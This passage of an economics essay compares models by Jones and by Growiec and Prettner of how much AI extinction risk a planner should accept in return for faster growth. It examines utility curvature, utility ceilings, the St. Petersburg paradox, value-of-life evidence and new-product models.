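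Growiec and Prettner separately calculate cutoffs for an AI takeover that either kills everyone immediately or brings much faster growth. With log utility and 10% growth, their planner would accept an extinction risk of up to about 20% at a discount rate of 3%, and up to about 40% at a rate of 1%. Jones uses a baseline discount rate of 2%, and his cutoff falls between their two.

At higher curvature the two calculations disagree completely. At a discount rate of 3%, Growiec and Prettner's cutoff for 10% growth is 0.18% when γ is 1.5 and less than 0.001% when γ is 2. (Their text gives one result, for 30% growth and γ = 1.5, as 0.0028%, but the entry in their table is 0.0028, which is 0.28%.)

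The reason is that they set their zero point at bare subsistence. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that amount. Since an average American spends roughly $47,000 a year, this is like assuming that a person could survive on one dollar a year. A year of life is then worth about 11 years of consumption when γ is 1, which isn't far from Jones's 6, but about 430 years when γ is 1.5 and about 47,000 when γ is 2. Nobody behaves as though life were worth as much as those last two figures, so the near-zero cutoffs at higher values of γ are far too low to guide a decision. The log results, where γ is 1, are a useful check on Jones's.

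If γ = 0.7, utility flattens more slowly than with log utility, and 10% growth in consumption makes utility grow by about 3% a year in the long run. At a discount rate of 3% or less, total discounted utility is then infinite, and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction. So when γ is below 1, steady growth can have the same effect as a singularity on the cutoff for acceptable risk.

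### The one-time gain that matches faster growth

How large would a one-time gain have to be to justify as much risk as raising growth from 2% to 10% forever? The two are equally good when they give the same welfare. Setting the formulas equal and solving for λ gives

λ = [(r + (γ−1) × 0.10)/(r + (γ−1) × 0.02)]^(1/(γ−1)), when γ is above 1

λ = e^(0.08/r), when γ is 1

At the baseline, consumption would have to rise 55-fold with log utility, 3-fold with γ = 2 and 1.9-fold with γ = 3. Jones's other model also has a 55-fold gain, but this is a coincidence. For γ = 2, the bracket is 0.12/0.04, or exactly 3.

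The value of a year of life doesn't appear in either formula. It affects how much risk a benefit can justify, but not how one benefit compares with another. Someone who thinks Jones values life far too low would still have to agree that, at γ = 2, tripling consumption once is as good as 10% growth forever.

These equivalents suggest that how much it matters whether AI brings a one-time gain or faster growth depends on γ. With log utility, no forecast of a one-time gain comes close to 55-fold, so a planner should care a great deal about whether growth accelerates permanently. With γ = 2, a one-time tripling is enough to match faster growth. That is far more than economists expect from AI in the next ten years, but less than Jones and Tonetti's formula gives for automating all but 5% of tasks.

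The 55-fold figure also depends heavily on how much the planner values the distant future. At a discount rate of 1%, it rises to nearly 3,000-fold, while the figure for γ = 2 rises only from 3-fold to 3.7-fold.

The cutoff also depends on how long faster growth lasts. Suppose growth rises to 10% for ten years and then returns to 2%, so that AI's benefit is a one-time gain of about 2.2-fold that arrives gradually. At γ = 2 the cutoff is then 3.5%, compared with 4.9% if growth stayed at 10% forever. If the 10% growth lasts forty years, the cutoff is 4.8%. It therefore hardly matters to this planner whether an economy can grow by 10% a year for centuries, or stay on the knife-edge that constant growth requires.

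Later years of growth matter much more with log utility, where the cutoff is 9% if fast growth lasts ten years, 24% if it lasts forty and 36% if it lasts forever. A planner with log utility who accepts a one-in-three risk is relying heavily on income gains that would come long after everyone now alive had died.

### A singularity that comes later

The last row of the table assumes that consumption becomes infinite on the day the planner adopts the AI. Even the singularity's most enthusiastic defenders expect it to take some years, so this assumption overstates its benefit.

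Suppose instead that growth stays at 2% until the singularity arrives after T years. At γ = 2, an immediate singularity adds 25 to welfare, because it removes everything that the term 1/c subtracts. A later one removes only what the term would subtract after year T, which is 25 × e^(−0.04T). The benefit therefore shrinks by 4% for each year of delay. Half of that decline comes from discounting and half from people getting richer in the meantime, which leaves less for the singularity to add.

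With a delay of 10 years, the benefit is 16.8 and the cutoff is 1 − 325/341.8, or 4.9%. The cutoff falls to 3.3% with a 20-year delay and 1.9% with a 35-year delay.

In the SIEPR article, Jones says that 10% growth would be "just as good as a singularity", because everyone would end up as rich as Bill Gates. At γ = 2, 10% growth starting now is worth almost exactly as much as a singularity ten years away, and more than any later one. An immediate doubling of consumption is worth as much as a singularity in 17 years, and an immediate 18% gain as much as one in 47 years.

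In Jones and Tonetti's slow path with full automation, income becomes infinite well after 2100. At γ = 2, a singularity 75 years away would justify an extinction risk of only 0.4%, less than an immediate gain of 7% would justify.

These figures are somewhat too low for a realistic explosion, since growth would speed up before the final date. On the 50-year explosive path described earlier, where growth starts at 2% and reaches 4% after 25 years, the cutoff at γ = 2 is 2.0%. If growth stayed at 2% until year 50 and consumption then became infinite, the cutoff would be 1.0%, so about half of the benefit comes from the faster growth beforehand. For an explosion that starts at 10% growth and takes ten years, the cutoff is 5.9%, compared with 4.9% if growth stays at 2% for those ten years.

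Delay also reduces the value of the other benefits. If a gain arrives ten years late, it loses 18% of its value with log utility, 33% with γ = 2 and 45% with γ = 3. A planner with a high γ therefore has the most reason to care about how quickly firms adopt AI, provided that the risk comes at the start, whatever happens later.

Growiec and Prettner also calculate how long certain extinction would have to be delayed for a planner to accept it in return for faster growth. With log utility, 10% growth and a 3% discount rate, it would have to come at least about 68 years after the AI takes over. At Jones's baseline with γ = 2, the minimum delay is about 152 years. Many people would find it shocking to accept the certain death of everyone alive then, and the result depends heavily on how steeply the planner discounts their lives.

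With log utility, delay doesn't reduce the cutoff for a literal singularity. Any fraction of an infinite benefit is still infinite, so a singularity in a thousand years would justify any risk short of certain extinction, just as an immediate one would. This holds only if consumption becomes infinite. If consumption immediately jumped to 100 times its old trend and growth then returned to 2%, the cutoff with log utility would be 40%. For a jump to 1,000 times the trend, it would be 50%. At γ = 2, the cutoff would be 7.1% in both cases, the same as for infinite consumption.

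## Why a ceiling on utility makes unlimited consumption worth little

When γ is 2, a thousandfold rise in consumption justifies the same extinction risk as infinite consumption, because both bring people almost to the utility ceiling. People are already close to that ceiling today, so neither would add much utility.

In the baseline calibration, a year at today's average American consumption has a utility of 6. With γ = 2 the ceiling is 7, so people already have 86% of the most utility that any amount of consumption could give them. With γ = 3 the ceiling is 6.5, and they have 92%.

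| Yearly consumption (today = 1) | Utility at γ = 1 | Utility at γ = 2 | Utility at γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 6.69 | 6.50 | 6.38 |
| 10 | 8.30 | 6.90 | 6.50 |
| 100 | 10.61 | 6.99 | 6.50 |
| Infinite | infinite | 7 | 6.5 |

At γ = 2, the best possible AI adds 1 to each year's utility, while extinction takes away 6. If consumption would otherwise stay at its current level, the planner breaks even when the chance of extinction is one in seven.

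The same numbers imply a limit on how many years of life someone would trade for wealth. Without discounting, 70 years at today's average consumption have a total utility of 420, and so do 60 years with unlimited consumption. Someone with γ = 2 would therefore give up at most ten of those 70 years for unlimited consumption. With γ = 3, they would give up at most between five and six. Readers who would give up more than ten years have a γ below 2, or value a year of life at less than six years of consumption.

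The ceiling is so close because of the way Jones calibrates it. Setting today's utility equal to v gives

ū = v + 1/(γ−1)

Here v is the utility people already have, and 1/(γ−1) is the most that more consumption could add. On Jones's figure of $40,000 for average consumption, a year of life is worth $240,000. Unlimited consumption would add only $40,000 to that at γ = 2 and $20,000 at γ = 3, if we price utility by how much of it an extra dollar buys today.

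### The formula for a singularity

Jones reduces the cutoff for an immediate singularity to two fractions multiplied together. With infinite consumption from the start, welfare is ū/r. Without AI, it falls short of this by the discounted value of the gap between people's utility and the ceiling, which the earlier formula for W puts at 1/[(γ−1)(r + (γ−1)g)]. The cutoff is that shortfall divided by ū/r:

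δ* = 1/[(γ−1)ū] × r/[r + (γ−1)g]

The formula for ū above makes (γ−1)ū equal to 1 + (γ−1)v. Substituting this, and dividing the top and bottom of the other fraction by r, gives Jones's result:

δ* = 1/(1 + (γ−1)v) × 1/(1 + (γ−1)g/r)

The fraction containing v is the share of the ceiling that people haven't yet reached. At γ = 2 it is 1/7, the same figure as before.

The fraction containing g is the part of the gap that ordinary growth would not close. At γ = 2, growth and discounting each shrink the gap by 2% a year, so growth alone closes half of its total discounted value. AI can close only the other half, so the cutoff is 1/7 × 1/2, or 7.1%.

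At γ = 3, people are closer to the utility ceiling, and ordinary growth moves them toward it faster. Their utility is 1/13 below the ceiling. That gap shrinks by 4% a year, twice as fast as consumption grows, so growth closes two thirds of it without AI and leaves one third for AI to close. The cutoff for extinction risk is therefore 1/13 × 1/3, or 2.6%.

The next table applies the formula to a wider range of γ. Jones gives the cutoffs for 1.01, 2 and 3, and the others are new calculations.

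| γ | Ceiling (ū) | Share of the ceiling not yet reached | Share of the gap that growth leaves open | Cutoff for an immediate singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 106 | 94% | 99% | 93% |
| 1.1 | 16 | 63% | 91% | 57% |
| 1.5 | 8 | 25% | 67% | 17% |
| 2 | 7 | 14% | 50% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 6.5 | 7.7% | 33% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 6.25 | 4.0% | 20% | 0.8% |

Both shares shrink as γ rises, so the cutoff falls steeply, reaching 50% when γ is about 1.13 and 10% when it is about 1.77. Most of the disagreement about how much risk a singularity could justify is therefore about where γ lies between 1 and 2, at least among people who accept the rest of the calibration.

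The formula also shows why a singularity has so little advantage over fast growth. An AI can at most close the part of the gap that ordinary growth leaves open. At γ = 2, growth of 10% a year already closes two thirds of that part, so infinite consumption adds only the remaining third.

### Where the ceiling disappears

The value γ = 1 separates utility functions with a ceiling from those without one. When γ is above 1, each doubling of consumption adds a fixed percentage less utility than the one before. These shrinking gains have a finite sum, however many times consumption doubles, and that sum determines the ceiling.

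When γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, so enough doublings will raise utility above any limit. When γ is below 1, each doubling adds more than the one before (41% more if γ = 1/2).

If γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption brings infinite utility, and the planner accepts any risk of extinction short of certainty. Jones calls this result "unappealing" and notes that a large literature in economics concentrates on γ above 1.

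But a ceiling doesn't by itself keep the acceptable risk low. At γ = 1.01, the ceiling is so high that utility today is only 6% of it, and the planner would still accept a 93% chance of extinction.

That ceiling is also almost impossible to approach. Each doubling of consumption adds 99.3% as much utility as the last, so utility flattens extremely slowly. Consumption would have to rise to about 4 × 10^27 times today's level for people to get halfway to the ceiling.

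No evidence from ordinary life could distinguish γ = 1.01, which puts a ceiling on utility, from log utility, which has none. Doubling someone's consumption adds 0.691 to utility with γ = 1.01 and 0.693 with log utility, and people's choices are far too inconsistent to reveal the difference. In this framework it is therefore more useful to ask what share of the maximum utility people have already reached, which depends on γ and v, than whether a maximum exists.

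### Log utility without literal infinity

As the earlier cutoffs for very large jumps showed, the 100% result under log utility needs literal infinity. To see how far below 100% a finite rise leaves the cutoff, suppose that a successful AI immediately raises consumption to X times today's level, where it then stays. Each year has a utility of 6 + log X, and at a discount rate of 2% welfare is 50 times that. Welfare without AI is 350, or 50 × 7, so the cutoff is

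δ* = 1 − 7/(6 + log X)

This approaches 100% as X grows, but very slowly, because multiplying X by ten adds only 2.3 to the denominator. The table compares log utility with γ = 1.01 and γ = 2. The figures are new calculations, except for Jones's results in the bottom row.

| Consumption rises at once to | γ = 1 | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times today's level | 34% | 33% | 7.0% |
| 1 million times | 65% | 63% | 7.1% |
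| 10^10 times | 76% | 74% | 7.1% |
| 10^30 times | 91% | 87% | 7.1% |
| 10^80 times | 96% | 92% | 7.1% |
| Infinite | 100% | 93% | 7.1% |

Even if AI raised each person's consumption to 10^80 times today's American average, a multiple roughly equal to the number of atoms in the observable universe, a planner with log utility would still refuse it if it had a 97% chance of killing everyone. For the planner to accept a risk of up to 99%, consumption would have to rise by a factor of about 10^301.

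Any physical limit on consumption therefore gives log utility a ceiling too, and the planner's caution again depends on how close people already are to it. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that output could grow about 100-fold before it reached limits on land and energy. If consumption per person could rise by the same factor and no further, a person's utility could reach at most 10.6 a year. People today would already have 57% of that, and the cutoff would be 34%.

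A defender of log utility can fairly reply that infinite consumption is impossible, which removes the case for accepting near-certain extinction. But a planner with log utility would still accept a one-in-three risk of killing everyone, about five times the risk that the planner with γ = 2 would accept for infinite consumption.

### The St. Petersburg game

Mathematicians met a similar problem three centuries ago in a gambling puzzle, which Daniel Bernoulli describes in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1738, translated into English in 1954). Peter tosses a coin until it lands heads. He pays Paul one ducat if the first head comes on the first toss, two if it comes on the second, four if it comes on the third, and doubles the prize for each further toss. Each possible toss adds half a ducat to Paul's expected winnings, because the prize doubles whenever the probability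 halves. The number of tosses has no limit, so the expected winnings are infinite. Yet Bernoulli's cousin Nicolas remarked that any reasonable person would gladly give up the chance to play in exchange for twenty ducats.

Bernoulli solved the problem by assuming log utility, under which an extra ducat matters less to someone who already has many. The enormous prizes late in the series then add very little. He calculated that the game is worth about four ducats to someone who owns 100 and about six to someone who owns 1,000.

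Bernoulli also prints a 1728 letter in which the Swiss mathematician Gabriel Cramer proposed two other solutions. The first puts a ceiling on utility. Cramer supposed that any sum above 2^24 ducats, about 17 million, would give him no more pleasure than 2^24 itself, which made the game worth 13 ducats. The second lets utility rise with the square root of money, which reduces the game's value to about 2.9 ducats. In modern terms the square root is CRRA utility with γ = 1/2, which has no ceiling but still gives the game a finite value.

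They worked only because the prizes grew slowly enough. The Austrian mathematician Karl Menger showed this in an essay finished by 1923, published in German in 1934 and reprinted in English as *The role of uncertainty in economics* (1979). He made the prizes larger, so that each toss doubled the utility of the prize rather than the amount of money. For someone with log utility, heads on the first toss would multiply their wealth by about 7, on the second by 55, on the third by 3,000 and on the fourth by 9 million. Every prize is finite, but expected utility is infinite again.

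Kenneth Arrow restated the argument in general terms in *Alternative Approaches to the Theory of Choice in Risk-Taking Situations* (1951). If utility has no ceiling, some sum of money has a utility of 2, another has a utility of 4, another 8, and so on, so someone can design a game with infinite expected utility. A ceiling makes this impossible. At γ = 2, no prize, however large, could add more than 1 to the utility of a year at today's consumption, so no gamble on that year's consumption could either.

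A planner with log utility who faces a singularity is in much the same position as Menger's player, except that a singularity is an infinite prize, while every prize in Menger's game is finite. Ruling out infinite consumption on physical grounds is therefore not quite enough to keep expected utility finite. Expected utility can still be infinite if the planner thinks consumption might settle at any of an endless series of higher and higher levels, and the probabilities fall too slowly. To rule this out, the planner also needs a definite limit on how high consumption could go.

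### Can log utility be defended?

Peters (2011), in *Menger 1934 revisited*, disputes Menger's proof, arguing that Menger counted the utility of the prizes but left out the price of the ticket. Under log utility, having nothing is infinitely bad, so a player would refuse to pay a price that might leave them with nothing, and some finite price is always too high.

Peters is right about the price, but the player's behavior is still very odd. In one version of the game Peters considers, the prizes are about $7, $55, $3,000, $9 million and so on. A player with log utility and $50,000 in savings would give all of it for a ticket, despite a seven-in-eight chance of ending up with less than $3,000. Peters accepts that real people would be unwise to play this way.

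The correction also does not help with extinction. Peters's argument uses an infinite loss to offset the infinite gain, but Jones gives death a utility of zero. The planner's loss is therefore large but finite, so it cannot offset the infinite utility of a singularity.

Peters has a different reason for using logarithms. For someone who can take the same kind of gamble repeatedly, the average logarithm of their wealth shows how fast it will grow over time, however they feel about money. This is a good argument for investors, who make many bets and reinvest their winnings. But humanity can't repeat a gamble once it has died out, and Peters says that mathematics can't offer much help with a gamble that comes only once.

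Another way to avoid infinite expected utility is to ignore very small probabilities. The French naturalist Buffon proposed this in 1777, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*. He reasoned that a healthy man of 56 doesn't worry about dying within the next day, although the chance is about 1 in 10,000, and that people could disregard anything less likely. This works well for the coin game, since the huge prizes are all very improbable, but it barely limits the planner, who could ignore any chance of survival below 1 in 10,000 and still accept an extinction risk of up to 99.99%.

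The standard theory of rational choice gives a more basic reason to reject infinite utility. Its continuity axiom requires that, when a person ranks three outcomes, some gamble between the worst and the best is exactly as good as getting the middle one for certain. If the outcomes are extinction, life without AI and life with a successful AI, the probability of extinction in that gamble is the risk cutoff, which is 7.1% for a singularity at γ = 2. If a singularity had infinite utility, no such gamble would exist, because any chance of a singularity would be better than life without AI, and certain extinction would be worse.

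As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, someone who believes infinite utility is possible could reject the axiom. But they would then have trouble making even easy decisions. Suppose one AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone and another has a 99% chance, and either would bring a singularity if it didn't kill everyone. With log utility, the expected welfare of both is infinite, so the planner has no reason to choose the safer one, even though it is clearly better. It seems wiser to conclude that log utility fails when consumption is infinite than to follow the 100% cutoff.

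## Whether utility has a ceiling, and what a year of life is worth

Even if utility can't be infinite, the extinction risk worth accepting depends heavily on γ, which measures how fast utility flattens as consumption rises. If consumption could rise 100-fold and no further, the planner would accept a 34% risk of extinction at γ = 1 but only a 7% risk at γ = 2. Economists estimate γ from people's decisions about how much to work, what to invest in and how much to pay for safety, and the estimates conflict. Decisions about paying for safety are the most similar to the planner's problem, and they imply the lowest values of γ.

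### Work, investments and surveys

When a worker's wage doubles, an extra hour of work pays twice as many dollars. But if the worker keeps the same hours, consumption also doubles, so each extra dollar is worth less. At γ = 1 each dollar is worth half as much, so the extra hour is exactly as attractive as before. At γ = 2 each dollar is worth a quarter as much, so the worker should work fewer hours. If the burden of an extra hour rises with the square of hours worked, doubling the wage would cut hours by 16% at γ = 2 and 24% at γ = 3.

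*A New Method of Estimating Risk Aversion* (Chetty 2006) turns this reasoning into an estimate by comparing how much people's work responds to extra income and to higher wages. The mean estimate of γ is about 1. A value above 2 would require wage increases to reduce work more sharply than the evidence shows. The working-paper version, *A Bound on Risk Aversion Using Labor Supply Elasticities*, draws on 33 studies of labor supply. People may get more out of spending when they work, for example because they need a car to commute, and this could affect the estimate. Chetty uses data on how consumption changes with work to bound the effect.

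Growiec and Prettner cite Chetty's paper when they call γ = 1.5 empirically reasonable, although its own mean is lower.

Estimates of γ based on investment returns are much higher. Shares have paid more than bonds on average, so people who hold bonds anyway must strongly dislike risk. In the standard model, the extra return investors demand is roughly γ times the covariance between share returns and consumption growth. Suppose consumption growth typically varies by 2 percentage points and share returns by 16. The covariance is then at most 0.02 × 0.16 = 0.0032, so each unit of γ explains at most about 0.3 points of extra return a year. An extra return of 3 points would require a γ above 9.

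Part of the gap between the two methods may come from spending that households can't quickly change. *Consumption Commitments, Unemployment Durations, and Local Risk Aversion* shows that such commitments make people more averse to moderate changes in income than to large ones. If half of a household's budget goes on rent, a 10% fall in income means a 20% cut in everything else. A household with γ = 1 then behaves as though γ were 2. After a large, lasting change, it would move house and again behave as though γ were 1. The planner is considering large, lasting gains, so estimates of γ from moderate income changes are probably too high for this purpose.

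Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, collected 1,021 estimates from 92 studies that use consumption data and distinguish attitudes to risk from attitudes to time. They found that published estimates are too high on average because of publication bias. Such bias can arise when researchers discard an estimate that people love risk because it looks absurd, but keep one that errs just as far in the other direction because it looks plausible. After correcting for the bias, Elminejad and colleagues put mean risk aversion at 1 in economics and at 2 to 7 in finance.

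They also found that economists usually choose higher values for their models than the estimates support. Jones defends γ above 1 partly by noting that a large literature concentrates on such values, but this may reflect habit as much as evidence.

Surveys of well-being give an estimate of γ near the low end. *The marginal utility of income* (Layard, Mayraz and Nickell, 2008) compared the reported happiness of people with different incomes in more than 50 countries and estimated γ at 1.26. The method assumes that a step from 5 to 6 on a happiness scale means about as much as a step from 7 to 8, which is hard to check.

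In *Diminishing Marginal Utility Revisited*, Kimball, Reck and colleagues (2024) instead used people's hypothetical choices to estimate curvature separately for several kinds of decision, including taking risks, spending now or later, and giving to others. They also asked how much more a dollar means to a poor family than to a rich one. The median curvatures ranged from 0.6 to 13.2, so a single γ may not describe all of these choices.

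### What people pay for safety

People trade money against survival whenever they take a dangerous job for higher pay or buy a safer car. The way these trades change with income gives another estimate of γ. Let V be the value of a year of life in dollars:

V = v × c = u(c)/u′(c)

Now let consumption rise by 1%. Utility u rises by c × u′/u percent, which is 1/v percent. The value of an extra dollar, u′, falls by γ percent. V is the first divided by the second, so it rises by the sum of the two:

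income elasticity of V = γ + 1/v

With v = 6, the elasticity is about 1.2 at γ = 1, 2.2 at γ = 2 and 3.2 at γ = 3. The formula holds for any smooth utility function, not just CRRA, with γ measured at people's current consumption.

The table shows what this means for the value of a whole life, if the average American's is worth $10 million.

| | Half the average consumption | Average | Twice the average |
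|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 2 | $2.1 million | $10 million | $43 million |
| γ = 1 | $4.4 million | $10 million | $22 million |
| Elasticity of 0.55 | $6.8 million | $10 million | $15 million |

The bottom row is closest to what economists have measured. Studies of wages and product prices put the elasticity at 0.5 to 0.6. Kaplow (2005), in *Value of a Statistical Life and the Coefficient of Relative Risk Aversion*, pointed out that this conflicts with financial studies, which often put γ well above 1 and so imply an elasticity at least as high. Kaplow adds that even a γ below 1 is hard to reconcile with an elasticity this low. If the elasticity is 0.55 and v is 6, γ is only 0.38.

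Surveys that ask people directly what they would pay for safety give similar results. *Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life*, a meta-analysis of such surveys, finds an elasticity of about 0.55 in richer countries and 1.0 in poorer ones. Lashkari's *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* raises the same problem for the paper in which Jones uses the $10 million value of life to justify paying $100,000 per person to avoid a 1% risk of death. With measured elasticities of 0.5 to 1, Lashkari gets a γ of roughly 0.3 to 0.8.

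New calculations at the baseline show how much the choice of evidence matters.

| Evidence | γ | Cutoff if consumption doubles once | Cutoff for 10% growth forever | Cutoff for an immediate singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of life, richer countries | 0.38 | 21% | 100% | 100% |
| Value of life, poorer countries | 0.83 | 11% | 80% | 100% |
| Labor supply | 1 | 9% | 36% | 100% |
| Well-being surveys | 1.26 | 7% | 17% | 31% |
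| Finance, low end | 2 | 3.7% | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| Finance, high end | 7 | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

The top two rows assume that v is 6 in both groups of countries.

Taken at face value, the evidence on safety also reverses one of Jones's conclusions. Jones reasons that life becomes more valuable relative to consumption as people get richer, so the rich should be more cautious about AI than the poor. At γ = 2, v is 2.5 for someone with half the average consumption and 13 for someone with twice the average, which gives cutoffs of 14% and 3.6% for an immediate singularity. But v rises with income only if the elasticity is above 1. With an elasticity of 0.55, doubling consumption would lower v from 6 to 4.4, and richer people would be more willing to gamble.

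There are good reasons to think the true elasticity is higher than 0.55. How much people will pay for safety should depend on the income they expect over many years, but a study that observes only their current pay also picks up temporary changes, which lower the estimate. If half of the variation in measured income were temporary or misreported, an estimate of 0.55 would correspond to a true elasticity of 1.1 and a γ of about 0.9. Reaching γ = 2 this way would require three quarters of the variation to be temporary or misreported, which seems too much.

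An elasticity of 0.55 also gives absurd results for very poor people. Someone living on $1,000 a year would value their life at $1.3 million, so they would pay $1,300, more than they spend in a year, to avoid a 1-in-1,000 chance of death. Hammitt and Robinson (2011), in *The Income Elasticity of the Value per Statistical Life*, study the problem of applying estimates from rich populations to poor ones. They find some support for elasticities above 1 in research on long-run growth and in comparisons between countries. An elasticity of 1.5 would put γ at 1.3.

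A γ of 2 or 3 is still possible, but people who rely on such values should explain why the value of life appears to rise much more slowly with income than their model predicts. I put more weight on values between 1 and 1.5, which fit the evidence on work and well-being and need only a moderate correction to the evidence on safety.

### New products

All of these estimates describe how much people value having more of the things they can already buy. In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, the economist Philip Trammell argues that this is the wrong way to judge long-run growth, because growth also brings new things to buy. Trammell imagines a society whose only consumer good is horses. Its economists would find that utility rises toward a ceiling as people get more horses. Yet a middle-class person today, with medicine and a telephone, seems better off than anyone could be with horses alone.

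Trammell argues that the fair comparison is with a society in which everyone has a million horses, because a person who felt like Genghis Khan for owning that many would be enjoying outranking other people.

Economists often adjust inflation figures for new products by estimating how much extra income would make up for not having them, and they count that amount as growth. Trammell argues that sometimes no amount would be enough. Extra income can make up for lacking a double-sized loaf, since it buys two ordinary ones, but it can't make up for lacking a vaccine if all it buys is more horses.

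Trammell's model divides consumption C equally among n products. Each product has its own ceiling, and total utility is the sum over all products. At γ = 2, with C and n both set to 1 today, the baseline calibration becomes

U = 7n − n²/C

If n stays at 1, this is the familiar 7 − 1/C. If n doubles while C stays at 1, utility rises from 6 to 10, above the old ceiling of 7. In his paper's abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023), Trammell concludes that standard growth models understate the benefits of growth.

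The model also offers a way to estimate how fast the range of products grows. Saving depends on how much people expect to value an extra dollar later, and new products keep that value from falling as quickly. The standard equation for the real interest rate becomes

real interest rate = ρ + γ × (growth of C − growth of n)

Suppose people's choices about risk imply a γ of 2, but they save as though γ were 1, and consumption grows by 2% a year. These two values of γ are consistent if the range of products grows by 1% a year.

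With that growth rate, an AI that immediately provided infinite amounts of every existing product, but invented none, would justify an extinction risk of up to 7.1%, the same cutoff as before. Consumption growth of 10% would justify a risk of 5.8%. But if AI also raised the growth of the product range from 1% to 1.5% a year, the cutoff would rise to 53%. If the range grew by 2% a year or more, welfare would be infinite and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction. Under this model, inventing new kinds of goods therefore matters far more than making existing ones abundant.

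The weak point is the assumption that every new product adds as much to life as earlier ones did. People probably got the most important products first, such as food, shelter and basic medicine. If each doubling of the range of products added half as much utility as the one before, total utility would again have a ceiling, however many AI invented.

Applying the formula to the past gives a rough test of it. At the growth rates above, Americans 150 years ago had about 5% of today's consumption and 22% of today's products. Under the formula, their lives had a utility of 0.6, less than a tenth of today's 6, which is hard to believe. Standard CRRA utility with γ = 2 is even less plausible, because it puts their utility at −13, which implies that they would have been better off dead.

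New products also can't resolve the conflict that Kaplow identified. Two workers in the same year have the same products available to them, so the value of life should still rise with income between them at an elasticity of γ + 1/v. Trammell's argument is a good reason to doubt that utility has a fixed ceiling, but it doesn't change the estimates of γ at any one time.

Trammell also concludes that people who care most about the distant future might want to slow the arrival of new products for a while. If extra consumption soon became worthless, rich societies would spend more of their money on reducing existential risk because they would have little else to buy, whereas new products give them other ways to spend it.

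### Risk and patience in one number

Trammell's model separates two attitudes that CRRA utility combines. In Jones's model, γ describes both how much the planner dislikes risk and how much the planner dislikes uneven consumption over time. People seem to dislike risk more than uneven consumption. A γ of 7, at the top of the range from finance, would imply a real interest rate of 15% if ρ is 1% and people expect growth of 2%, but savers accept lower rates than that.

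Growiec and Prettner acknowledge the same limitation in their model and suggest Epstein-Zin preferences as a remedy. These preferences, which Larry Epstein, Stanley Zin and Philippe Weil developed around 1990, use one number for the planner's willingness to shift spending over time and another for attitude to risk. The planner first values each possible future, then applies the separate attitude to risk when comparing gambles between them.

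In a simplified version, the planner adds up log utility over time to get total welfare W, but maximizes the average value of 1 − e^(−kW) instead of the average of W. This quantity cannot exceed 1, even if W is infinite. Setting ū to 2.5 and k to 0.0072 keeps the planner's willingness to pay for a small reduction in extinction risk the same as in the baseline, so the two planners differ only in how they treat large gambles.

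| If the AI works | Cutoff with ordinary log utility | Cutoff with extra aversion to risk |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption doubles once | 9% | 8% |
| 10% growth forever | 36% | 23% |
| Immediate singularity | 100% | 28% |

The cutoff for a doubling barely changes, because the value people place on life already reflects how they trade money against small risks of death. The cutoff for a singularity falls from 100% to 28%. A planner can therefore save like someone with log utility and still refuse to accept near-certain extinction for a chance at infinite consumption. Choosing k is difficult because people's everyday choices involve small risks and reveal little about how they would treat a gamble this large.

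### Why Growiec and Prettner accept so little risk

Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at bare subsistence, which is why their cutoffs are so far below Jones's when γ is above 1. They don't state how far above subsistence people live today, but readers can infer it from their results with log utility.

If C₀ is today's consumption as a multiple of subsistence, g₀ is growth without AI and g₁ is growth with it, the cutoff formula rearranges to

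log C₀ = [(g₁ − g₀)/δ* − g₁]/ρ

They use 1.75% for g₀, and their cutoff is 45.4% when g₁ is 30% and ρ is 3%. Together, these values imply that log C₀ = 10.76, which is where the 47,000-fold multiple mentioned earlier comes from.

With log utility the exact figure matters little, because even a 47,000-fold difference adds only 10.76 to utility. At higher curvature it matters a great deal. At γ = 2, AI can add almost nothing for people who consume 47,000 times the subsistence level, because they already have 99.998% of the maximum possible utility, compared with 86% in Jones's calibration.

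The next table uses 30% growth and a 3% discount rate. Its last column is a new calculation with v set to 6 and Growiec and Prettner's other assumptions unchanged.

| γ | Value of a year of life in their model, in years of consumption | Their cutoff | Cutoff with v = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 8% |

At γ = 2, changing the value of life alone raises the cutoff almost 7,000-fold. This brings it close to the 6.3% that Jones's baseline gives for 30% growth, and the remaining gap comes from the models' different assumptions about the discount rate and growth without AI. Growiec and Prettner conclude that a planner with realistic risk aversion should avoid AI unless it is almost completely safe, but that conclusion depends on their zero point as well as on γ. With v at 6, a planner with γ = 1.5, the value they call realistic,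 would accept a risk of up to 16%.

Their idea of tying zero utility to subsistence is still useful if we combine it with Jones's evidence on the value of life. If v is 6 for an American who consumes $40,000 a year, and we choose a lower level of consumption at which life would have zero utility, only one value of γ in a CRRA utility function fits both.

| Yearly consumption at which life has zero utility | Implied γ | Cutoff for an immediate singularity |
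|---|---|---|
| $500 | 1.14 | 48% |
| $1,000 | 1.25 | 32% |
| $2,000 | 1.42 | 20% |
| $5,700 | 2 | 7.1% |

Many people who live on $1,000 or $2,000 a year want to go on living, so this argument favors a γ below about 1.4. The argument assumes that the same γ applies from extreme poverty to the average American income. Utility could instead flatten slowly up to a comfortable income and quickly above it, and the ceiling might then be close. The evidence on safety doesn't suggest this, since the value of life seems to rise more slowly with income in rich countries than in poor ones.

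## Longer lives, future generations and the discount rate

The dispute over γ matters much less if AI also helps people live longer. Jones thinks that an AI capable of raising growth to 10% a year would surely reduce mortality too, for example by curing cancer and heart disease. Halving the death rate raises the risk cutoff for 10% growth from 4.9% to 29.0% at γ = 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% at γ = 3.

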